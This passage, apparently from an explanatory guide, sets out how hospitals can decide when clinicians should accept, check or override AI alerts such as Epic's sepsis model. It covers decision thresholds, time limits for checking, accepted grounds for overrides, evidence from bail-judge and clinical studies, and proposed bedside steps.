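Epic released a second version in 2022 that is clearly better. Wong and colleagues compared it with the old version, which ran in the background. When each was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 7% to 14% of the patients the old version flagged had sepsis, roughly half the new version's rate. The new version's correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, so a nurse who dismisses one may lose useful time. These results could somewhat overstate the new version's performance, because clinicians could see its alerts, and an alert may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis.

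The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would considerably reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining ones would be no more accurate.

Performance also varied between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, on a scale of 0 to 100. At those thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so a nurse who changes hospitals cannot assume that a score means the same thing. The model did worst at the two specialist referral centres. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern for the first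 version, which performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, all of which are common in intensive care.

Epic advises against relying on a score from a patient's first hour in the emergency department if there is no blood count result yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis before a usable score was available, so their nurses and doctors had to recognise it without the model.

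### Why staff dismiss warnings

False alarms are the best-documented reason clinicians reject correct warnings. People who have seen too many wrong or useless warnings respond less to later ones, which is called alert fatigue. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) write that frequent false positives erode trust and make clinicians less responsive. When Brigham and Women's replaced its own records system with a commercial one in 2015, the number of drug alerts rose about fivefold, and staff began overriding some types much more often. Unlike the old system, the new one warned about potassium and magnesium orders in patients with kidney problems, and these warnings accounted for half of the kidney-related overrides that pharmacists reviewed.

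Some warnings come too late to be useful. Mirugwe cites an evaluation in which the accuracy of Epic's first model fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A clinician who has already sent the culture learns nothing from an alert that comes afterward. Closing it doesn't harm the patient, but it teaches the clinician that closing alerts is harmless.

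The nurse Melissa Beebe made a similar complaint about BioButton, a wearable monitor that UC Davis Health tried out. She told Scientific American that managers had said it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding, but that it measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, which change late in such a stroke. It could not detect the earlier signs, drowsiness and slurred speech. Beebe says nurses were identifying the sickest patients faster than the device did. UC Davis Health decided not to adopt it, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

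BioButton's alerts also reported a change in vital signs without specifics, so nurses had to work out what to do. Systems that assign someone to respond to the alert and specify a next step have had better results. Nguyen and colleagues describe Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid response nurse reviews the model's output and contacts the treating team if necessary. Hospitals that used it gave antibiotics sooner. In another programme, five emergency departments combined automated monitoring with remote consultations and nurses who guided staff through sepsis care. The share of patients who received every required element of that care rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. That was a before-and-after comparison of the whole package, so the software may have contributed little to the improvement.

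Staff also judge a new tool by the ones it replaced. The hospital in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, which interviewed 20 TREWS users, had previously used a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a few general criteria for inflammation and organ dysfunction. Anyone who had spent years closing that pop-up would have had to unlearn the habit before TREWS could help. One expert warned Scientific American that introducing unvalidated tools creates "mistrust in a generation of clinicians".

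Clinicians appear to trust AI least for the patients for whom a missed warning would matter most. Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026). About 75% trusted AI for stable patients, but 44% trusted it for patients in intensive care or the emergency department. In the study's tests of alert designs, 90% preferred alerts that they could opt into, and 73% were more accepting of alerts that did not overtly mention AI. Hospitals should be wary of both preferences, because an opt-in warning does not reach a nurse who does not suspect a problem, and staff who do not know that a recommendation comes from AI cannot follow a protocol for overriding it.

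### What a 12% or 40% alert should mean at the bedside

How a sensible clinician responds to an alert depends heavily on its positive predictive value. Suppose 12% of one sepsis system's alerts are correct, as with Epic's first model, and 40% of another's are. Suppose also that a quick bedside examination raises suspicion in 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of those without it. The examination figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way with others.

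| | 12% system | 40% system |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis per 100 alerts | 12 | 40 |
| Patients to examine for each one with sepsis | about 8 | 2.5 |
| Patients treated needlessly for each one with sepsis, if staff treat everyone | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of sepsis after a worrying examination | 35% | 73% |
| Chance of sepsis after a reassuring examination | 3% | 14% |

Neither system is accurate enough to justify treating every flagged patient without an examination, at least when the treatment can do harm and the patient is stable enough to wait a few minutes. If each examination takes five minutes, staff using the 12% system spend about 42 minutes examining flagged patients for each one who has sepsis. With the 40% system, they spend 12 or 13 minutes.

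The last row matters most for overrides. With the 12% system, a reassuring examination lowers the risk to about 3%, roughly the share of all hospital patients in the Epic study who had sepsis, so the clinician can reasonably override the alert and check again later. With the 40% system, the same examination leaves a 14% risk, which is higher than the risk after the weaker system's alert alone, so the clinician should order a blood test or ask a colleague before overriding. The risk at which treatment becomes the better choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

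The calculation assumes that the examination and the software make unrelated mistakes. If both fail on the same hard cases, the risk after a reassuring examination is higher than the table shows.

It also shows that an override rate is a poor measure of how well clinicians judge alerts. A clinician who judged every alert from the 12% system perfectly would reject 88 out of 100. Mirugwe cites a health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. That percentage could be the same whether staff picked out nearly all the patients with sepsis or clicked at random.

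## Setting the grounds for an override and the time allowed to check

An alert that is right 12% of the time can be worth acting on if the treatment does little harm and a missed case is likely to be fatal. If the treatment is dangerous and the patient can wait, staff may still need to check an alert that is right 80% of the time. A hospital can estimate the harms of treatment, missed cases and delay in advance, so that a nurse does not have to weigh them during an emergency.

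### Sorting recommendations by how soon someone must act

Depending on the recommendation, staff have seconds, minutes or up to an hour to respond. How much they can reasonably check also depends on whether they can undo the action and what happens by default if nobody responds.

| | Seconds | Minutes | Up to an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Monitoring software flags a probable cardiac arrest | An AI ECG reader flags a blocked heart artery | A sepsis alert fires for a patient who is not in shock |
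| Time standard | At most ten seconds to feel for a pulse | ECG recorded and read within ten minutes of arrival | Antibiotics ideally within an hour if sepsis is probable |
| Can staff undo it? | Mostly: they can stop compressions | They can cancel a call to the cardiologist, but not a procedure on the artery | They can stop antibiotics, but cannot quickly remove litres of fluid |
| Suggested default | Start resuscitation | Repeat the ECG and call the cardiologist | Send the alert to a second clinician |

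The two shorter standards come from general emergency practice. Resuscitation courses teach staff to spend no more than ten seconds feeling for a pulse, and chest pain pathways commonly set a target of ten minutes for an ECG. Both apply to a diagnostic step that comes before treatment, so any check of an AI recommendation has to fit within those times. A hospital whose policies set different times should use those.

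The sepsis standard comes from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026). Its international panel of 69 people recommends giving antibiotics, ideally within one hour of recognition, to patients with probable sepsis and to anyone with possible septic shock. For possible sepsis without shock, the panel suggests a rapid investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours of the first suspicion if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock, it suggests holding off on antibiotics and monitoring closely. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit, told CHEST Physician that the guideline had "backed off a bit" from insisting on the first hour. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for all these timings as very low, so the one-hour target is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't prove that a patient treated at 65 minutes will do worse.

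The guideline's one-hour limit runs from recognition and its three-hour limit from first suspicion. It does not specify whether an AI alert counts as either, so the protocol has to define this. Suppose a hospital starts the one-hour clock when the alert appears, and its staff need 35 minutes to take blood cultures, prepare the drug and start the infusion. They then have 25 minutes for checking, or 10 if the alert goes unread for the first 15.

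The patient's condition can also shorten the time available to check the same alert. The guideline lists signs of unstable shock that a nurse can see or measure without software, including mottled skin, an ashen appearance, confusion and severely low blood pressure. A sepsis alert for a patient with these signs belongs in the minutes column. A single time limit for all sepsis alerts would be too long for that patient or needlessly short for the others.

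Starting treatment by default is suitable when staff can stop the treatment and it does little harm in the meantime. Someone can reverse a closed-loop oxygen device's action only if they notice it, so the device's time limit has to cover how long a wrong setting could go unnoticed.

### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that a recommendation is right for this patient. Let F be the harm of following it when it is wrong, and R the harm of rejecting it when it is right. Following it causes an average harm of (1 − p)F, because harm arises only when the advice is wrong. Rejecting it causes an average harm of pR. Following is better when (1 − p)F is smaller than pR, which rearranges to:

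p > F ÷ (F + R)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades to decide when a disease is probable enough to treat. *The threshold model revisited* describes the threshold as the probability at which a decision-maker is indifferent between giving a treatment and withholding it.

Suppose a sepsis alert for a patient on dialysis has a 30% chance of being right, and the hospital's protocol attaches two orders to it, one for antibiotics and one for a full dose of intravenous fluid. The harm values in this section are illustrative, use an arbitrary scale, and are not based on clinical data.

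| | Antibiotics | Full fluid dose |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if followed when wrong (F) | 1 | 6 |
| Harm if rejected when right (R) | 9 | 9 |
| Threshold, F ÷ (F + R) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average harm of following | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Average harm of rejecting | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Better choice | Follow | Override |

An alert can therefore justify one order but not another. If the screen offers both orders only as a package, the clinician will get one of them wrong whether they accept or reject it. In the Nevada case, Adam Hart objected only to the fluids.

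The example favors giving the fluids in two ways. It uses the probability of sepsis as the probability that the fluid order is right, but a dialysis patient can have sepsis and still be harmed by a rapid infusion. It also assumes that a patient who is refused fluids gets no alternative treatment. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign accepts that some patients in unstable septic shock may need a drug to raise their blood pressure at the same time as fluids. If starting that drug early cut the harm of refusing the full dose from 9 to 4, the threshold for giving the fluids would rise to 0.6.

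Dividing the treatment can have the opposite effect. If the first 250 ml of fluid had an F of 0.5 and an R of 2, its threshold would be 0.2, and the same alert would justify giving it. Staff could then examine the patient again before giving more. The guidelines allow this, though they differ in emphasis. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests at least 30 ml per kilogram in the first three hours for septic shock, about 2.1 litres for a person weighing 70 kg, and adds that clinicians should consider the individual patient and reassess often. Hu, Zhou and colleagues report in *A narrative review of advances in emergency and critical care medicine* that the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's 2025 guideline gives "up to" 30 ml per kilogram, with frequent reassessment. Both bodies expect clinicians to adjust this starting point, but a hospital that programs an automatic order for the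 full amount makes it a fixed dose.

Examining the patient changes p. In the earlier worked example, when 12% of alerts were correct, a worrying examination after an alert raised the chance of sepsis to 35%, which was high enough to justify antibiotics but not fluids. When 40% of alerts were correct, it raised the chance to 73%, which was high enough to justify both.

#### Where the numbers come from

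The value of p should come from the hospital's own records of how often the alert was right at the setting in use. It should not be taken from the score on the screen, because a score of 30 out of 100 does not necessarily mean a 30% chance of sepsis. Good results on old records also do not guarantee a benefit. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes once a hospital used it.

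F and R are harder to measure, but the threshold depends only on their ratio. A committee can therefore ask its clinicians how many patients they would treat needlessly to avoid leaving one untreated who needed it. The table implies answers of nine for antibiotics and one and a half for the full fluid dose. Clinicians already make such judgements. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, whereas doctors want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy.

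A single pair of values will not suit every patient, though. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes cases where the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent from cases where they are related. They are probably related in sepsis, since a patient in shock is more likely to be septic and also has more to lose from a missed treatment. Separate values for patients with and without shock would be a reasonable start.

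### How long a check is worth

Checking a recommendation prevents some wrong acceptances, causes some wrong rejections, and takes time. Suppose that staff would follow the advice if they did not check it. Let s be the share of wrong advice that the check catches, and r the share of right advice that it leads staff to reject. The check pays if:

s(1 − p)F − rpR > harm of the delay

Suppose the advice is right 80% of the time, the harm from following wrong advice (F) is 6 units, and the harm from rejecting right advice (R) is 9. The check catches 80% of wrong advice and wrongly rejects 5% of right advice. On average, it prevents 0.8 × 0.2 × 6 = 0.96 units of harm and causes 0.05 × 0.8 × 9 = 0.36, a net gain of 0.60. If each minute of delay does 0.1 units of harm, averaged over all patients for whom the advice is checked, the check is worth making if it takes less than six minutes. If each minute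 does 0.6 units, the limit is one minute.

The hospital should use the shorter of the two time limits, the one based on the harm of delay or the one found by counting back from the treatment standard. Either limit works only if staff can finish the check within it. If a check takes four minutes and the limit is one minute, the hospital needs a faster check or has to go without one.

A check also has to be capable of changing the decision. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked this out for diagnostic tests. They derived two thresholds: below the lower one the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing, and only in between is the test worthwhile. The same holds for checks of AI advice. If p is below the treatment threshold, staff would reject the advice without a check, so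 the benefit of checking comes from the right advice it rescues. With the F, R, s and r above, the check pays in these ranges:

| Harm done by the time the check takes | Range of p in which the check pays |
|---|---|
| None | 12% to 91% |
| 0.5 (five minutes at 0.1 per minute) | 17% to 82% |
| 3.0 (five minutes at 0.6 per minute) | None |

In the fastest emergencies, where delay is as harmful as in the last row, a five-minute check does more harm than good however accurate the software is. The protocol should then require staff to follow or reject the recommendation at once, according to the threshold. Above the 91% in the first row, checking would make things worse even if it took no time, because staff would reject more good advice than bad, weighted by harm.

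The harm per minute is the least certain number in the calculation. The two published estimates for sepsis described at the start imply numbers of deaths that differ about 18-fold. If a hospital calculated a limit of six minutes from the higher estimate, it would get about an hour and three-quarters from the lower one. The treatment standard is therefore likely to set the limit for sepsis. The harm of delay should also include any harm to other patients who wait while a nurse checks this one.

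#### What the intensive care simulation implies

The rates of 80% and 5% are invented. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice. At those rates, by this calculation, having physicians check a reasonably accurate system would do more harm than good. With p, F and R as before, the check prevents about 1.00 units of harm and causes 2.09, a net harm of 1.09 units before counting any harm from delay. Even at the favourable ends of the study's confidence intervals (91% and 21%), the net harm is 0.42 units.

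That result overstates the harm because it counts every stopped safe recommendation as a full wrong rejection, with R at 9. The physicians who stopped the AI's dose had already chosen a dose of their own, which may have been just as sound. If stopping safe advice did an average of 1 unit of harm, the check would gain 0.76, and the gain would fall to zero at about 4.3 units of harm.

The study's other limits have the opposite effect. Staff on a busy night would probably catch less than 83% of more ordinary errors, and those errors would also do less harm, which lowers F. Whether checking is worthwhile depends mostly on what the clinician does after rejecting the recommendation. A protocol that requires an alternative treatment with every override lowers R, which makes checking worthwhile in some cases where it otherwise would not be.

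### Facts that justify an override

All of this assigns p to the alert, but clinicians treat individual patients. In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. Paul Meehl, another psychologist, quoted him in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book that compared expert judgement with simple formulas. In all of the about 20 such comparisons available by then, the formula had done at least as well as the experts.

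Meehl nevertheless allowed for exceptions. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would abandon the prediction. The formula is no worse than before, but its prediction did not take the broken leg into account.

The example is persuasive because anyone can verify the fact, it almost settles the outcome, and the formula did not include it. "He seemed tired at lunch" is also something the formula did not include, but it would be a poor reason to bet against 90%. A protocol can use Meehl's example as a standard for the grounds it accepts, of which four seem defensible:

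- **A fact the system lacks.** The patient has a dialysis catheter that is not in the record, or has already received the recommended drug in the ambulance. The clinician should be able to name the fact and explain how it changes the decision.
- **Faulty input.** The software has used an old blood pressure or another patient's blood result. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign warns that fingertip oxygen readings are less accurate in patients who are in shock, have darker skin, or have saturations below 90% or above 97%. A clinician should therefore be able to override an oxygen controller that depends on such a reading, pending a blood gas test. Weight can also mislead. For patients with a body mass index above 30, the guideline allows adjusted or ideal weight in the fluid calculation. For someone who weighs 140 kg and has an ideal weight of 70 kg, this could halve the dose from 4.2 litres to 2.1.
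- **A patient outside the intended population.** The maker developed the tool for adults and the patient is 15, or the tool needs a blood count that the laboratory has not yet reported.
- **A contraindication.** The finding may be correct, but the treatment would be dangerous for this patient, as with penicillin for someone who has a serious allergy to it.

These grounds affect different parts of the threshold formula. Faulty input or a patient outside the intended population makes the advice less reliable, which lowers p. A contraindication raises F but may leave the probability of sepsis unchanged. A missing fact can lower p or raise F. If clinicians record which ground applies, the hospital can work out whether to look at the software, its input data or the treatment tied to the recommendation.

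Staff can check most of these grounds in a minute or two, and hospitals can prepare for some in advance. If dialysis is a known reason to withhold the full fluid dose, the order can include a question about it so that the nurse doesn't have to remember it under pressure.

Other common reasons should not count on their own. The value of p already reflects how often the alerts are wrong, so a clinician who rejects an alert above the threshold because "these alerts are usually wrong" is counting the same doubt twice. A single reassuring test, such as a normal result for procalcitonin, a blood marker of infection, would also be a weak reason to dismiss a sepsis alert. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign states that clinicians should not rule sepsis in or out on one biomarker, and it suggests using clinical evaluation alone, rather than clinical evaluation plus procalcitonin, to decide whether to start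 antibiotics.

### Whether a hunch is enough

Many experienced nurses would object that this list leaves out their most valuable asset, their intuition. They may sense that a patient is deteriorating, or that an alert is wrong, well before they can name a reason. This intuition is a kind of evidence, since it may reflect experience with thousands of earlier patients. But staff also have hunches against the software when it is right.

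The time-limit formula shows how good a hunch has to be. Leaving delay aside, acting on it pays only if:

s ÷ r > pR ÷ ((1 − p)F)

The left side is how many times more likely the clinician is to object when the advice is wrong than when it is right. With p at 0.8, F at 6 and R at 9, the right side is 6. In the simulation the ratio was 83 to 29, or just under 3. For antibiotics after the 30% alert, it would have to be nearly 4. A coin toss has a ratio of 1, so overriding at random does harm whenever the advice is above its threshold. The ratio is very large when a broken leg is the reason for overriding a prediction that someone will go to the cinema that night, because hardly anyone with a leg in plaster goes.

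No study gives that ratio for nurses' hunches about AI alerts. The most careful measurement of discretionary overrides is from the courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decided whether to detain defendants before trial. An algorithm scored the risk that a defendant would commit a new offence or fail to appear in court, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18% of 37,855 cases. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

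Whether such overrides are right is hard to tell because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. A strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will also look more accurate than a lenient one, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Defendants reached the judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use differences between strict and lenient judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

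The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by tossing a coin when they overrode the algorithm. Overall, 90% did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version of the paper published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the successful judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to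 an out-of-state address, which predicted little. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. An emergency doctor who missed a case of sepsis last week may similarly overreact to the next few alerts.

These findings complicate the first ground on the list, because a fact can be new to the system and still mislead. The clinician also needs a reason to think that the fact changes the outcome. The findings also count against giving senior staff general permission to override on instinct, since experience did not distinguish the good judges from the bad. A hospital would also struggle to identify its own best 10%, because even with about 600 cases per judge, individual estimates were generally too imprecise to assess one person's performance reliably.

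Bail hearings differ from bedside care in ways that probably favour clinicians. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. A nurse can examine the patient and look again ten minutes later. Bail judges also have a single legal aim, while a clinician who departs from a recommendation may be respecting the patient's wishes.

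Evidence on whether physicians should depart from guidelines is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others, which examined guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures, and that many physicians' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and others found in 2022 that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more. In child welfare, where software scores reports of possible abuse, some research suggests that caseworkers' overrides improve accuracy and may reduce racial disparities. Discretion seems to help when people have relevant information that the system lacks, and to hurt when they only weigh the same information differently.

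An unexplained doubt should entitle any clinician to use the whole time limit, examine the patient again and ask a colleague for a second opinion, but it should not settle the matter by itself. These checks will often turn up a fact that the protocol accepts as grounds for an override. If time runs out without one, staff should go ahead with an easily reversed step, such as a first dose of antibiotics, if the recommendation is above its threshold. If the step cannot be undone, such as giving a large volume of fluid to a patient with failing kidneys, they should hold the order until a senior clinician decides.

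## Writing the steps to follow at the bedside

A nurse with ten minutes to spare cannot work through a threshold formula. The protocol has to turn the hospital's time limits and permitted grounds into a few actions that staff take in the same order every time:

1. Look at the patient and form a first impression, if there is time.
2. Read the recommendation, including what it asks for and when the software produced it.
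3. Run a short contradiction check: right patient, right data, no known contraindication, and a patient who fits the finding.
4. Accept the recommendation, change it, reject it or escalate it.
5. Say the decision aloud.
6. Start the alternative.
7. Set a clock time to look again.

Nobody has tested this proposed sequence as a whole. Most of the research concerns the first step, and the participants in those experiments had no patient in front of them.

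### Whether to judge before seeing the advice

Someone who forms a view before seeing the advice can compare the two, but may also stick to that view when the advice is better. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, discusses both possibilities.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test under time pressure. In its second experiment, 316 people recruited online chose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through sets of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and a second-best or wrong one otherwise. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, while others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Half worked against on-screen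 timers.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice first | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Timer, advice first | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 55 | 76% | 44% |

With the timer running, people who answered first followed poor advice less often but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Over 100 puzzles, answering first would prevent about six agreements with poor advice and add 23 minutes, or nearly four minutes per agreement prevented. Fourteen seconds is longer than the whole pulse check in a suspected cardiac arrest, but it hardly matters when staff have an hour to give antibiotics.

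The benefit of judging before seeing the AI's opinion is harder to find among clinicians. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 US physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after assessing a written case. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and took 631 seconds per case, against 82% and 688 seconds for those who judged first. Neither difference was significant, though the AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Six of the 43 physicians in the judge-first group did not follow the instructions in at least some cases, and busier staff would presumably do so less often.

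In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment in which veterinary radiologists read X-rays, judging before seeing the AI's findings seems to have made participants less responsive to its advice, whether right or wrong. Those who had committed to a reading changed only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. On the findings that were easiest to verify, participants who saw the AI's flags from the start did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Judging first can therefore protect people from the AI's errors, but it is a disadvantage when the AI is more accurate than they are, as it was here.

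*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. Five junior endocrinologists who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's output ended up agreeing with it more closely than three others who had it from the start. The two groups were similarly accurate. They were also tiny and not randomised, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that judging first guarantees independence from the AI.

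*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to emergency care. Thirty-five clinicians worked through timed cases of injured children and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. When the AI system summarised the findings and then gave a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those without AI, and decisions took no longer. In a third of those decisions, the clinician had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians changed 15 answers from wrong to right after a correct recommendation appeared and two answers to wrong after an incorrect one, although the system gave three times as many correct recommendations as incorrect ones.

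About half of the clinicians' first answers came before they had heard the examination findings. If a protocol requires only a "first impression", clinicians may therefore give one based on the ambulance report. The protocol should specify what they must see before giving it, such as breathing, skin colour, alertness, blood pressure and any lines or catheters.

On this evidence, the order of steps should depend on the type of recommendation. A cardiac arrest alert should appear at once. A triage nurse or a prescriber can enter their own level or dose before the software shows its number, as the physicians in the Imperial College simulation did. A sepsis alert reveals its conclusion by appearing, so a hospital can at most ask the nurse to look at the patient before opening the score and the orders. Patients may also prefer that clinicians judge first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing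 AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician in the written scenario had done so.

A clinician using a language-model assistant should also leave their first impression out of the prompt. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. The prompt in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tells the model to ask whether the clinician wants to share an assessment and, if not, to analyse the case alone. In an emergency, it is simpler to paste in the findings and leave out the suspected diagnosis.

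### What it costs to slow people down

Asking for a judgement first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to stop and think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions on 199 people without medical training. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. They either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

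When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing conditions followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. They found the right ingredient in 27% of those cases, compared with 8% for the other group. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all questions, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which the designs that best reduce over-reliance tend to annoy people.

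A 30-second wait on each of 30 alerts would take 15 minutes out of a nurse's shift and produce no new information about any patient. Walking to the bed also delays the nurse's click on the alert, but the nurse learns something about the patient. A hospital that wants a pause should have staff use it to examine the patient, and should keep compulsory pauses for steps that staff cannot easily reverse, such as giving a large volume of fluid.

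Pauses also suit some decisions better than others. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of AI support for sepsis treatment, critical care clinicians felt more friction when the AI intervened in standard decisions, such as giving fluids or vasopressors for low blood pressure, than when it addressed how much fluid to give. Clinicians are therefore more likely to think carefully about a forced question on fluid volume than about one on whether low blood pressure needs treatment.

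### The contradiction check

In the check, the clinician looks for one fact that would make the recommendation wrong or unsafe. This should take less than a minute, which a hospital can confirm by timing it in a simulation.

| Question | Where to look | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right patient? | Wristband against the name on the alert | Reject it, and find the patient it belongs to |
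| Is the data right and recent? | Time of the last blood pressure and blood results, and whether any are missing | Measure again, then reread the recommendation |
| Is the treatment safe for this patient? | Allergies, dialysis, heart failure, drugs already given | Change or reject that order, and keep the finding under review |
| Does the patient fit the finding? | The patient | Examine again or escalate |

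None of these questions requires the clinician to consult the software's explanation. The protocol has to direct staff to recheck the patient, because the Imperial College physicians did not do so more often when the advice was unsafe. The last question needs the most judgement, since a patient who does not look septic may still be septic. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look again or ask a colleague, but does not on its own justify rejecting the recommendation.

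If staff have only seconds to respond to an alert, they confirm that they have the right patient and check for breathing and a pulse. They leave the other questions until someone has started treatment.

### Choosing, and giving a reason

Accepting a recommendation means carrying out all of it. Changing it means carrying out only part of it, such as giving the antibiotics without the full fluid dose or increasing an infusion by less than recommended. Rejecting it means doing something else, and the screen should have a field for recording what that is. Escalating means passing on the decision with a deadline and an interim treatment, so "I've called the registrar" is incomplete on its own.

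Many hospital systems make clinicians type a reason before they can dismiss an alert. This might make them think, and it gives reviewers something to read, but it also makes disagreeing slower than agreeing. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation testbed for psychologists working with AI, found that even a small extra burden on overrides moved decisions towards the AI's recommendation. That result needs confirming with emergency staff, but it suggests that requiring a reason only for overrides could lead clinicians to accept wrong recommendations.

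At the other extreme, a single "dismiss" button is quick but records a considered refusal and an irritated click in the same way. A reasonable compromise is a separate button for each reason to override, so that one touch records both the refusal and the reason: missing fact, faulty data, wrong population, contraindication, or unexplained doubt. Choosing "unexplained doubt" should start a second look instead of closing the alert. Accepting should also take one touch, so that neither answer is easier. Anyone who needs to add detail can do so once the patient is stable.

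### Saying it aloud, starting the alternative and looking again

Some participants in Mastrianni and colleagues' study worried that departing from the AI's recommendation would make teammates distrust them or bring legal trouble. A surgical trainee expected to be more afraid of going against it in a real emergency. Using standard wording to override the AI makes disagreement a routine part of the work and lets the rest of the team know that the plan has changed.

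The statement needs to include the decision, the reason, the alternative and when the team will reassess the patient: "I'm not giving the full fluid order, because she's on dialysis. We're giving 250 ml and looking again at 14:35." The person who will act on it repeats it back. This takes about ten seconds and makes it obvious to everyone in the room if the clinician has no alternative.

The alternative can be a treatment, a test or a period of observation, but observation counts only if someone has a set time to return and knows what would change the plan, neither of which is specified by "keep an eye on him". The time should depend on what the clinician has started. Fifteen minutes suits a patient given a small volume of fluid, while an hour might suit one who looks well after a weak sepsis alert.

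### What happens if nobody answers, or the AI is off

The default action needs a time limit and a person responsible for it. If an alert only passes between busy clinicians' screens, it can circulate for an hour without anyone seeing the patient, so the last step has to be someone going to the bedside.

| | Seconds | Minutes | Up to an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Probable cardiac arrest on a monitor | AI finds a blocked heart artery on an ECG | Sepsis alert, patient not in shock |
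| If nobody answers | Emergency call goes out after ten seconds; the first person to arrive starts resuscitation unless the patient is clearly breathing or awake | At three minutes a technician repeats the ECG and the nurse in charge calls the cardiologist | At ten minutes the nurse in charge goes to the bed; at 20 the senior physician takes over |
| What never starts by default | Nothing further: the team decides on drugs and shocks | A procedure on the artery | A large volume of fluid |
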